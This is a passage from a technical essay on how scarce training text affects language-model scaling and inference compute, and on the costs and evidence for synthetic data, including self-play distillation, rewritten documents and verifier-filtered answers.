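If a developer can't increase the amount of training text, D, ten times the training compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the inference compute per token. If the developer can also add text, they split the increase between parameters and text, and inference compute per token rises only 3.2-fold.

The table compares the two situations, starting from Chinchilla and using the corrected constants. Inference compute is per token and relative to Chinchilla's.

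| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Inference compute, text fixed | Loss, text fixed | Inference compute, text growing | Loss, text growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1.97 | 1× | 1.97 |
| 10× | 10× | 1.93 | 3.2× | 1.92 |
| 100× | 100× | 1.91 | 10× | 1.89 |
| 1,000× | 1,000× | 1.90 | 32× | 1.86 |

At first, a shortage of text hardly affects a model's quality, but it immediately increases the compute needed to run the model. With 100 times Chinchilla's training compute and the same text, a developer gets a model with 7 trillion parameters. With enough text, a model with about 316 billion parameters would reach the same loss using a fifth of that training compute, and running it would take 1/22 as much compute per token.

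A shortage of text limits quality more as the model grows. With only as much text as Chinchilla had, even an infinitely large model could only match a model trained on plentiful text with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute. Epoch AI similarly calculated that, with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, larger models could add the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before progress levelled off.

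A fixed amount of text also rules out overtraining, because only one model size then reaches a given loss. The developer can no longer use extra training compute to reduce inference compute.

Repeating text lets developers still trade some training compute for lower inference compute, because each further pass uses training compute without making the model larger. A model half the size of Chinchilla needs 2.6 times as much text to match it, and by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, about 2.7 passes would be enough. A quarter-size model needs 21 times as much text, which is more than any number of passes can provide. Under Qin and colleagues' extrapolated law, repetition would not be enough even for the half-size model. Distillation can also reduce inference compute, as Kim and colleagues' small model shows, but the developer must first train the ensemble and generate text with it.

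Mixture-of-experts models also ease the problem somewhat, because developers can add parameters without raising compute per token in proportion, though the chips still need enough memory to hold all the parameters.

### What more text is worth

Additional text is more valuable when a model is heavily used. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, training on 1% more text lets a developer match Chinchilla's loss with 0.97% fewer parameters. Training compute stays about the same, but each served token takes 0.97% less compute. For the imagined service with 300 million daily users, this saves about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year, a quarter of the compute used to train Chinchilla. The extra 1% is 14 billion tokens, so each added token of training text saves about 10¹³ FLOP a year, enough to run the model on 75 tokens. The saving is proportional to the number of users.

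This use is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its research, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Reasoning and search can make additional text less valuable, because a model that can work out an answer needs to learn less beforehand. If reasoning substitutes for a tenfold increase in training compute, as in the estimate Ruiloba Portilla cites, then under the 20-to-1 rule it also substitutes for a 3.2-fold increase in text. That estimate comes from science and mathematics tests, where long reasoning helps most.

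Repeated sampling can partly make up for a shortage of text, but it also multiplies the inference compute each parameter requires. This is why, under the Train-to-Test laws, the best models are small and heavily overtrained.

Which effect is stronger depends on the task and on how often people use the model for it. On hard mathematics, formal proofs and programs with good tests, a developer with few users can replace some training with long reasoning or many attempts, so text becomes less valuable. The model must still have been trained on enough relevant text to sometimes produce a correct answer.

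If millions of people use a model for the same checkable tasks, most of the compute goes to their attempts, and text that makes a smaller model good enough becomes more valuable. The same is true of everyday work such as translation, summaries and short replies, which involves a huge number of tokens and usually gains less from long reasoning. Small models have the least advantage on the hardest questions.

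Text keeps its value for tasks that depend on rare facts, because reasoning cannot replace it. Even heavy use does not justify choosing a very small model for these tasks, because it would retain fewer of the facts.

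## Synthetic data as inference compute turned into training data

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between inference-at-deployment and inference-during-training. Inference-at-deployment is extra compute used on a user's request. In inference-during-training, a developer uses extra compute to get better output from a model, then trains a model on that output. The developer uses this compute once, and if the training works, the trained model gives better answers without extra compute for each request. The output also gives the developer something to train on when human text is scarce.

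Ord cites unconfirmed reports that OpenAI made training data for o3 by running o1 many times. In an earlier version of his essay, published by Forethought, he suggests how this could work outside mathematics and programming. A model could write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep only the best. It could also rate human-written documents so that the developer can discard the weak ones, which uses inference compute to improve the training data without generating new text.

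### The argument in four premises

The case for turning inference compute into training data has four premises:

1. With extra inference compute, a model produces better output than it does in a single pass.
2. The developer can recognise the better output, or the method makes it better by construction.
3. Training on that output improves what the model does in a single pass.
4. The improved model can start the next round and produce better output still.

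A single improvement needs only premises 1 to 3. Continuing improvement needs all four.

Repeated sampling, search and long reasoning all improve results on many tasks with checkable answers. Extra inference does little for some tasks, such as recalling facts the model never learned, so a developer needs evidence that it helps on the particular tasks the training data will cover.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive generation-verification gap as a case where selecting among several of a model's answers is right more often than taking a single answer. Majority voting produced such a gap on three of the paper's test sets. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that one version of the gap grows steadily with pre-training compute, so larger models may have more to gain from their own output.

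A selection method can also select for the wrong traits. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) trained a judge model on correct solutions from one family of models and incorrect ones from another. The correct solutions happened to be longer, and the judge learned to reward length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. Random errors did less harm. Another judge scored each of 1,000 responses 16 times and gave fully consistent verdicts on only 24% of them, yet training with it still worked, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out.

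Some methods need no judge. For example, a program can multiply two prime numbers, then record the product as the problem and the factors as the answer. This produces a hard problem with an answer that is certain to be right.

Training on the results of extra inference has moved the gain into the model's parameters if the model then does better on new problems without that inference. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested this with the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They trained a network to imitate a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search while doing no search itself. Imitation doesn't always work this well. An earlier team's networks for Atari games had fallen well short of the search they imitated, even with 800,000 examples.

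Anthony and colleagues then used the trained network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Running the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it only a 56% win rate against the original version. Training the network therefore improved the search far more than using the same extra compute per move to run more simulations.

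In each round, the network can at most match the search it imitates, so progress stops when search no longer finds better moves than the network does. Errors can also build up over rounds, which in language models can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the algorithm that Jones used in his Hex experiment, satisfies all four premises unusually well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and no human games. It starts from random play, the tree search chooses each move, and the rules determine the winner. Training then reduces

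(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, v is the result the network predicted, π is the probability the search gave to each move and p is the probability the network gave to it. The sum runs over the possible moves. The last term discourages large parameters θ. Training therefore makes the network's choices more like those of the search, and the new network guides the search in later games. Ord describes this as amplification followed by distillation.

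In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips. The fully trained version won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for the game of Go, provides a measure of how much of the gain from search reaches the network's parameters. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the final system with search and 3,055 for its network alone. The network began with random moves and became about as strong as a human professional without looking ahead, but most of the system's superiority over human players still depended on search. According to Ord, after 40 days and 29 million games the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would choose.

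The team also trained a network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training, so in this case generated data was better than human data for training a strong player.

Generating the data took most of AlphaGo Zero's compute. In a shorter, three-day run, it played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each simulation takes one forward pass through the network, that is about 1.6 trillion forward passes. Training used 1.4 billion positions, each taking about as much compute as three forward passes, so generation used several hundred times as much compute as training.

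Language models lack several of AlphaZero's advantages. The rules of Go determine the correct score for every finished game, while most text has no such score. Self-play also supplies an unlimited number of new games against an equally strong opponent. Ord suggests that a language model could reason at length and then learn to give the same answers without the reasoning. He warns that the gains from repeating this might level off quickly, or that each round might take too long or require a much larger model.

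### Can a model create information it lacks?

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 60 heads, and programs a simulator to produce heads 60% of the time. A million simulated tosses will add no information about the real coin. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that a synthetic sample can contain no more Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, than the sample used to make it.

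Li and colleagues apply the same objection to models that train on their own output. Let X be what the model should learn and Zₜ the model after round t. If nothing else enters the process, the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

where I(X; Z) is the information that the model contains about X. It can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise.

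Their reply is that successful methods do let something else in. If a signal S, such as a test result, affects which outputs the developer keeps, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The added term is the information the signal provides about X beyond what the model already contains. A pass-or-fail check yields at most one bit per attempt, which it reaches only when half the attempts pass. At a pass rate of 5%, it yields about 0.29 bits.

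The signal must also stay independent of the model. In another example from Li and colleagues, a judge inferred its own grading criteria and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers never changed. The work is unfinished and they give few details, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

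Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply differently in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Under the theorem, anything that follows from the data counts as already known, however much computation it would take to work out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games, but a real model can learn a great deal from them.

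Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can produce something learnable by training language models on the output of simple programs called cellular automata. Each program starts with a random row of 64 cells that are on or off, and updates every cell 48 times based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models were trained to predict the final row from the first. With one update rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, the output looked random and the models made no progress. With a third, the models kept improving slowly as training continued. All three rules take the same compute to run, so using inference compute does not by itself produce useful training data.

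The two replies differ on what a verifier contributes. Li and colleagues treat a proof checker as a source of new information. But a proof checker is a fixed program whose rules already determine which proofs it accepts. If a model has learned those rules, the checker mostly saves it from having to work out their consequences without error, which fits Finzi and colleagues' account better. By contrast, a laboratory experiment or a user's reply can supply facts that no amount of computation would have produced.

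### Where the gain comes from

Synthetic data can improve a model in four ways, and one method often combines several.

| Source of gain | What the synthetic data adds | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher | Knowledge and skill from the teacher's own training | A small model trained on a large model's answers | The teacher's ability |
| Outside verifier | Evidence about which outputs are right | Programs that pass tests | Tasks with reliable checks |
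| More computation | Consequences that the model could not reach in one pass | Moves found by tree search | What follows from existing knowledge |
| More learnable form | New wording, order or connections for the same content | Several explanations of one fact | The content of the source |

The developer of the strongest existing model has no stronger teacher model to generate its training data. An experiment that uses a stronger teacher may therefore overstate how much synthetic data could relieve that developer's data shortage.

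Models can learn more from data in a form that is harder to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. Working out the final position was straightforward when the moves came first, but when the position came first, the models had to infer how the game had reached it. Their predictions were worse in this second order, but by the researchers' measure they learned more of the game's structure. The difference disappeared with small amounts of compute, and Finzi and colleagues caution that a high score on their measure does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

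### A fixed collection of facts

A fixed collection of documents is a harder case than a game, because most of its facts do not follow from rules. Rewriting the documents cannot supply facts they omit, but it can state explicitly what they imply. For example, if one page says that Ann is older than Ben and another says that Ben is older than Carl, a synthetic page can say that Ann is older than Carl.

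*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested how much a model can learn from a collection of documents. Training on repeated rephrasings of the documents soon brought little further improvement. The paper's method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and ideas in the documents and has a model write about the connections between them. GPT-4 Turbo used it to turn 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million synthetic tokens. Training a model on these tokens gave 80% of the improvement in accuracy that it got from having the documents available while answering.

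*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, describes the goal as data efficiency, meaning that the model learns more from the text it has. But GPT-4 Turbo may have added its own knowledge, so the result does not show whether the benefit came from putting the text in a better form or from using a stronger teacher. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, came closer to separating the two. Their rewriter was the same size as the final model and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens, and they still found a benefit. However, they also trained the rewriter on 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model.

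EntiGraph produced 350 synthetic tokens for every source token. That ratio is practical for a small set of important documents, but for a large pre-training set it would produce far more text than any developer could train on today.

### What a synthetic token costs

Training a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Rewriting a document with an M-parameter model adds 2M FLOP to read each source token and 2M to write each new one. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues therefore put the total at 6N + 4M per rewritten token. If the two models are the same size, this is 10N, about 1.7 times the compute needed to train on human text.

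When answers are checked and a share p of attempts pass, the generator needs 1/p attempts on average for each answer the developer keeps, so generation compute is 2M/p per accepted token. The table's figures for checked answers, and the figures for reuse and other generator sizes, are calculated from these compute formulas and are not published measurements.

| Training text | Generation, per token | Total with training | Relative to human text |
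|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0 | 6N | 1 |
| Rewrite, equal-sized model | 4N | 10N | 1.7 |
| Rewrite, model a tenth the size | 0.4N | 6.4N | 1.1 |
| Rewrite, model ten times the size | 40N | 46N | 7.7 |
| Checked answer, 50% pass | 4N | 10N | 1.7 |
| Checked answer, 5% pass | 40N | 46N | 7.7 |
| Checked answer, 5% pass, used in four training runs | 10N | 16N | 2.7 |
| Checked answer, 0.1% pass | 2,000N | 2,006N | 334 |

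The calculation assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source, that passing and failing answers have the same length, and that questions are short. It leaves out the compute used to run the verifier and train the generator. Except in the row on reuse, it also assumes that the developer uses each synthetic token in only one pass of one training run.

As with pass@k, the number of attempts needed must be calculated from each problem's own pass rate. If half the problems have a pass rate of 50% and half have one of 1%, getting one accepted answer to every problem takes an average of 51 attempts per problem. The easier problems take 2 attempts each on average and the harder ones take 100, so the harder ones use nearly all the compute. Using the average pass rate of about 25% would give an estimate of only four attempts per accepted answer.

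A smaller generator saves compute only if its pass rate falls proportionally less than its size. With a tenth of the parameters and the same 5% pass rate, it reduces the total from 46N to 10N. If its pass rate falls to 0.5%, the saving disappears. Reusing synthetic text saves compute more dependably, because a developer who trains a family of models on the same text only has to generate it once.

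Chips are inefficient at generating text, which can raise the financial cost further. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues expect this to be manageable for synthetic data, because the operator can process many short documents at once.

A developer who has run out of text but still has compute may find even a factor of 7.7 acceptable. If pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, as Kim and colleagues estimate, it would grow by that much in about a year and a half. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from a synthetic token compared with a fresh human one.

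Heavy use of a model can also recover the compute used to generate its synthetic data and train on it. Suppose a developer generates answers, keeps the 5% that pass a check, and trains on the resulting 100 billion tokens. Suppose also, optimistically, that the model then does as well in one attempt as it previously did in 20. Each token of a later answer saves generating 19 others at 2N each, or 38N, so the developer recovers the compute after about 120 billion tokens of answers. The imagined service with 300 million daily users would produce that many in less than a day. If training gave only a hundredth of that saving, recovering the compute would take a month or two.

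## Training on rewritten documents

Researchers have measured the value of a synthetic token most closely for rewrites, synthetic documents that restate human ones. The developer gives a model a web page and an instruction, such as to turn the page into questions and answers, and trains another model on the output. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) includes an example in which a sentence tracing the Delphi method to the American military of the 1950s and 1960s becomes a question about where the method came from and a short answer.

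Training on a page a second time repeats the same sequence of tokens, which the model can start to memorise. A rewrite puts much the same content into different words, so the model has something new to predict. The format often changes too. In samples that Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues examined, 84% of the lines in the original pages were prose, compared with 29% in rewrites generated with a prompt for a table.

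A model that writes a textbook from scratch has no source page, so all the facts come from its own training. Models that rewrite a source page also add claims that aren't in it. One rewrite that Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues print gives 1999 as the founding date of an African development programme, a date that isn't in the source. Yu and Xiong asked a model with about a billion parameters to reformat 1,000 pages, and only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source. After they trained the model with a reward for faithfulness, the figure rose to 96.1%.

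### The best share of rewrites

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on human web text, rephrased web text, synthetic textbooks and mixtures of these. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on human text. When the training set was large, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds human text reached the same loss as human text 5 to 10 times faster. Training on synthetic textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when the training set was small. The best share of rephrased text varied with model size and training set size but settled near 30%.

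The 5- to 10-fold saving leaves out the compute used for rephrasing. This estimate assumes that a 7-billion-parameter generator supplies a third of the text and uses 4 FLOP per parameter for each rewritten token. For a trained model with 3 billion parameters, rephrasing would add about 50% to the training compute, reducing the saving to roughly 3- to 7-fold. For a model with 100 million parameters, rephrasing would take about 16 times as much compute as training, so the mixture would use more compute in total than human text alone.

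Small generators seem to work nearly as well as large ones, which reduces the compute needed for rewriting. Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text. In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of a larger rewriter levelled off at about 3 billion parameters, and that a rewriter's own test scores were a poor predictor of how useful its rewrites were. Models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on their rewritten dataset scored 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points higher, averaged over 14 tests, than models trained on an earlier synthetic dataset. Both datasets were synthetic, so this comparison doesn't show how useful rewrites are relative to human text.

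Generating more synthetic text from existing documents eventually stops helping. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) used a 123-billion-parameter model to turn mathematical web pages into new training material, then trained existing models of 1 to 8 billion parameters further on it. The gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models reached their best performance with fewer tokens, about 1 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for the 3-billion-parameter model. If the generator read and wrote equal amounts of text, producing each token would take about ten times as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter model on it.

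### A scaling law that charges for rewriting

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues added the share of rewrites to the Chinchilla law. Their formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available. The first two terms are the usual penalties for limited size and limited text. E was a constant in the Chinchilla law, but here it depends on the share of rewrites:

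E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The formula divides the test text into a part of size λₙ that is more like the human training text and a part of size λₛ that is more like the rewrites. The constant ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the first part compared with human text, and ρₛ how well human text covers the second part compared with rewrites. Replacing human text with rewrites raises the loss on the first part and lowers it on the second. If the test text comes from the same source as the human training text, the second part is empty and the best share of rewrites is zero.

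F is a penalty for repetition, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues:

F = P·(1 − R)^s·((1 − R)D/T − 1)

P and s are fitted constants. The last bracket is the number of passes over the human text after the first, and F is zero if there are none.

The compute budget is

total compute = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The 4 covers reading the source and writing the new version. The budget leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter.

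#### With plenty of human text

In the first experiment, human text was unlimited. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and rewrites of it by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They fitted the law to about 600 runs, nearly all of them between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Then they trained four larger models with different shares of rewrites. Each had 21.9 billion parameters and trained on 76 billion tokens, which took about 10²² FLOP. They tested on Paloma, a set of 16 text sources that includes web pages, encyclopedias, social media and code.

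When fitted only to the smaller runs, the law predicted the losses of the four large models to within 1.4% of the measured values. The table shows how rewrites changed the loss in bits per byte, which is like the usual loss but uses base-2 logarithms and averages over bytes instead of tokens. The middle column is calculated from the published constants.

| Share of rewrites | Change in E under the fitted law | Measured change at 10²² FLOP |
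|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.076 | – |
| 32% | −0.082 | −0.078 |
| 50% | −0.080 | −0.073 |
| 100% | −0.015 | −0.009 |

Making rewritten documents 10% of the training data gives most of the gain. Raising their share from 10% to 50% makes little difference, but training on rewrites alone loses nearly all the benefit, much as Kang and colleagues found.

The best share of rewritten text rises with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, because the trained model grows while the rewriter stays the same size, so rewriting takes less compute relative to training. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model has about 550 million parameters, and making a rewritten token takes twice as much compute as training on it. For the 21.9-billion-parameter model trained at 10²² FLOP, making a rewritten token takes a twentieth as much compute as training on it, and rewriting 32% of the training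 text adds only 1.7% to the training compute. If rewriting took no compute, the fitted law would give a best share of about 33% for every model size.

Under this law, a model trained on human text alone would need about 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture at 10²² FLOP. A second fit, to a larger set of runs, gives 12 times, with a 95% interval of 6 to 45, so this multiple is very uncertain.

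The model trained with 32% rewrites predicted 10 of the 16 text sources better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This is evidence that a rewriter's ability does not cap the ability of a model trained on its output. But the rewriter was a version of SmolLM2 that its developers had tuned to follow instructions, which made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The model trained with rewrites beat the untuned version on only 3 of the 16 sources, and even the model trained without rewrites beat the tuned version on 6.

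The improvement was also uneven. Code accounts for a third of the total gain on Paloma, although at most 0.8% of the lines in the rewrites are code. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code, and its rewrites contain many more lists and headings than the original pages, so its knowledge of code or the new formats may have helped. On the two sources drawn from C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages, the mixture did slightly worse than human text alone. Average accuracy on question-answering tests barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%.

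Rewriting helped much less when the human text was better. On DCLM, which already gave a lower loss than FineWeb-Edu, the best share of rewritten text was about 8% and the gain was 0.006 bits per byte, a fourteenth of the gain on FineWeb-Edu. The DCLM runs used less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the result could differ at larger scales.

#### With 5 billion human tokens

The second experiment is closer to a real data bottleneck, because the developer has only 5 billion human tokens. The rewriter is the same size as the final model and is trained on those tokens and a few examples from a stronger model. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues tested four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and had each rewriter produce many versions of each document. They compared mixtures against repetition at equal total compute, including rewriting.

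At every size, the model trained on the best mixture beat the best model trained on human text alone. For the model with 3 billion parameters and a compute budget worth 24 passes over the human text, the best share of rewrites tested was 71%. With that share, the model trained on about 58 billion tokens of rewrites and made nearly five passes over the human text. Its loss was about 1.165 bits per byte, compared with 1.512 after 24 passes over the human text alone. Overfitting accounts for part of the gap, since the best version saved during the human-only run had a loss of 1.241.

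The best share increased with the compute budget, this time because further passes over the human text did more and more harm. A larger rewriter added little. When the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on rewrites from the 3-billion-parameter rewriter, the best mixtures closed at most 22% of the gap between the two model sizes.

Rewriting was less useful for answering questions. The 3-billion-parameter model did better when trained on human text alone until the budget exceeded six passes, and the smallest model did so at all but one budget. On mathematics and code, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with the mixture at every budget.

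The comparison may underestimate how well repetition can work. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues chose their training settings using a small model trained for one pass over its text, and their models trained only on human-written text began to get worse after three passes. Kim and colleagues found that training on repeated text needs much stronger weight decay, so better settings would probably reduce the advantage of rewriting.

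### Training the rewriter on what the model has not learned

Yu and Xiong tested a more elaborate method, SynPro, also with limited human text. A generator of about a billion parameters rephrases and reformats the human documents, and reinforcement learning rewards it for clear writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model being trained. To estimate a document's usefulness, they briefly train the model on a reference set of language tasks and measure how much its loss on that document falls. Whenever the model stops improving, they update the generator, produce a new batch and continue training.

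Each model got a tenth of the text that the 20-to-1 rule calls for. The table compares SynPro with repetition, and with as many tokens of fresh human text as the SynPro model trained on in total. "Effective tokens" is the amount of fresh text that gives the same average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests.

| Parameters | Human tokens | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro | Accuracy, repetition | Accuracy, SynPro | Accuracy, fresh text |
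|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The two larger models did slightly better than models trained on 57 and 70 billion fresh tokens. Results varied by test, however, so they don't show that the synthetic text could replace fresh text in general. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro scored 45.9% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 40.6% for fresh text. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best continuation of a passage, SynPro scored 49.2%, compared with 52.6% for fresh text. Much of SynPro's training text consists of questions and answers, which probably helps on tests in the same form.

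The gain over repetition is better supported. SynPro also lowered the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out human text, from 2.855 to 2.771. When Yu and Xiong built the generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, most of the benefit remained, with 32 billion effective tokens. Other developers' models still scored the text for quality and faithfulness, so some outside knowledge could have entered through those scores.

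Training and running the generator took 26.7% of all GPU time for the 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. These shares are modest partly because the models trained on the synthetic documents many times. If the larger model had trained on each document only once, generating the documents would have taken more GPU time than training on them.

### The forecast that rewriting stops helping

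Qin and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion in July 2026. They treat repetition and rewriting, which they call paraphrasing, as two ways to derive D′ extra tokens from D human ones, and replace D in the Chinchilla law with

effective tokens = D + η·D′

The effectiveness η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. A value of 1 means that it is just as useful, and 0 means that it is useless. Writing r for D′/D, they fit

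η = (ceiling / r) × (1 − e^(−r / ceiling))

The ceiling is the most that derived text can add, as a multiple of the human text. Muennighoff and colleagues used the same curve for repetition, with a constant ceiling of about 15. Here the ceiling depends on the number of parameters and the human tokens per parameter:

ceiling = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ

The exponents ρ and σ are negative for both methods, so derived text is worth less when the model is larger or has more human text to train on. Its value falls much faster for rewriting, where the exponents are −1.52 and −1.30, than for repetition, where they are −0.42 and −0.41.

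Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of human text and 120 billion tokens derived from it. SmolLM2 rewrote each document up to 16 times. The ceilings below are calculated from their published constants, and the last four rows are extrapolations.

| Parameters | Human tokens per parameter | Ceiling, repetition | Ceiling, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
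| 50 million | 20 | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million | 20 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 billion | 20 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 22 billion | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.10 |

At 20 human tokens per parameter, rewriting is clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition is clearly better above about 190 million. For a 7-billion-parameter model, unlimited rewriting would help only as much as 3% more human text. Qin and colleagues conclude that rewriting becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above. They are inconsistent about whether this also requires at least four times the Chinchilla amount of human text, but by their constants rewriting adds almost nothing even at the Chinchilla amount.

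### Testing the conflict

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues cite their 21.9-billion-parameter model as evidence against this forecast. It trained on about 52 billion human tokens and 24 billion tokens of rewrites. By Qin and colleagues' constants, this mix is worth roughly 60 billion fresh tokens, so the model should have had a higher loss than the one trained on 76 billion fresh tokens, but its loss was 7% lower.

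The formula could not have predicted this, whatever its constants, because it assumes a rewrite is worth at most as much as a fresh human token. That assumption is reasonable for Qin and colleagues' test text, which came from the same collection as their training text, Dolma 3. But Paloma includes code and social media, which are scarce in a collection of educational web pages. Rewrites also play no role in Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues' own formula when the test text matches the human training text, and their large model gained almost nothing on ordinary web pages.

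Their large model also had enough human text. It trained on only about 3.5 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20, but that was the best ratio for the compute budget under their scaling law, and the model it outperformed trained only on fresh text. The result is therefore good evidence that rewrites can broaden a narrow training set, even for a large model, but weak evidence that they can replace human text that has run out.

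The difference in how compute is counted does not explain the conflicting results. Qin and colleagues did not count the compute used to generate the rewrites, and including it would make rewriting look worse. For a 50-million-parameter model, where rewriting has the higher performance ceiling, generating a rewrite with SmolLM2 takes about 23 times as much compute as training on it.

The experiment with 5 billion human tokens is a fairer test. For the 3-billion-parameter model, which had 1.7 human tokens per parameter, Qin and colleagues' constants imply a higher ceiling for repetition, yet mixtures with rewrites did better. However, Qin and colleagues adjusted weight decay for repeated text, which makes repetition more competitive. They also tested repetition and rewriting separately, while the best mixtures in the 5-billion-token experiment used both.

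Yu and Xiong's results fit Qin and colleagues' law better. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model had 2 human tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the constants give a ceiling of about 11 for rewriting and 8 for repetition. Rewriting outperformed repetition, and it lowered the loss both on held-out text from the training collection and on other text. When human text is this scarce, rewriting probably helps a model learn more from it.

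The forecast for 7 billion parameters is much less certain, because it extends the law to models 12 times larger than any used to fit it. When Qin and colleagues fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the predictions were typically off by about 8%, which is as large as the gain from rewriting in the 21.9-billion-parameter model.

The experiments of Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues and of Yu and Xiong also leave out the case that matters most for keeping inference compute low. In all their tests with scarce text, the models had fewer than 10 distinct tokens of human-written text per parameter. A developer who overtrains a small model may already have hundreds per parameter and want thousands. Qin and colleagues' law predicts that rewriting would add very little in that case.

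A decisive experiment would train models of 600 million, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters with 2, 20 and 100 distinct human tokens per parameter. For each combination, it would compare repeating the human text, rewriting it, and mixing the two at equal total compute. The rewriter would be trained only on the same human text, and training settings would be tuned separately for each method. Further runs with more fresh text would convert the results into effective tokens. Every model would be scored on held-out text from the training collection and on a broad set like Paloma. If rewriting stopped lowering the loss on both sets as models grew, Qin and colleagues would be right. If the gain lasted only on the broad set, rewrites would be supplying variety the human text lacked. If it lasted on the held-out text too, rewriting could relieve a shortage of text for large models.

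One run of the 7-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, with compute equal to eight passes over the data, would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, five times as much as the largest run so far. A first step that needs much less compute would be to score the existing 21.9-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu pages they did not see in training.

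## Training on generated answers that can be checked

Rewriting starts from text that people have already written. When software can check an answer, a developer needs only a supply of problems, because a model can write the solutions. The method is a loop:

1. A model writes many answers to each problem.
2. A verifier checks the answers, and the developer discards the ones it rejects.
3. The developer trains the model on the answers that remain.
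4. The trained model answers the problems again, and the loop repeats.

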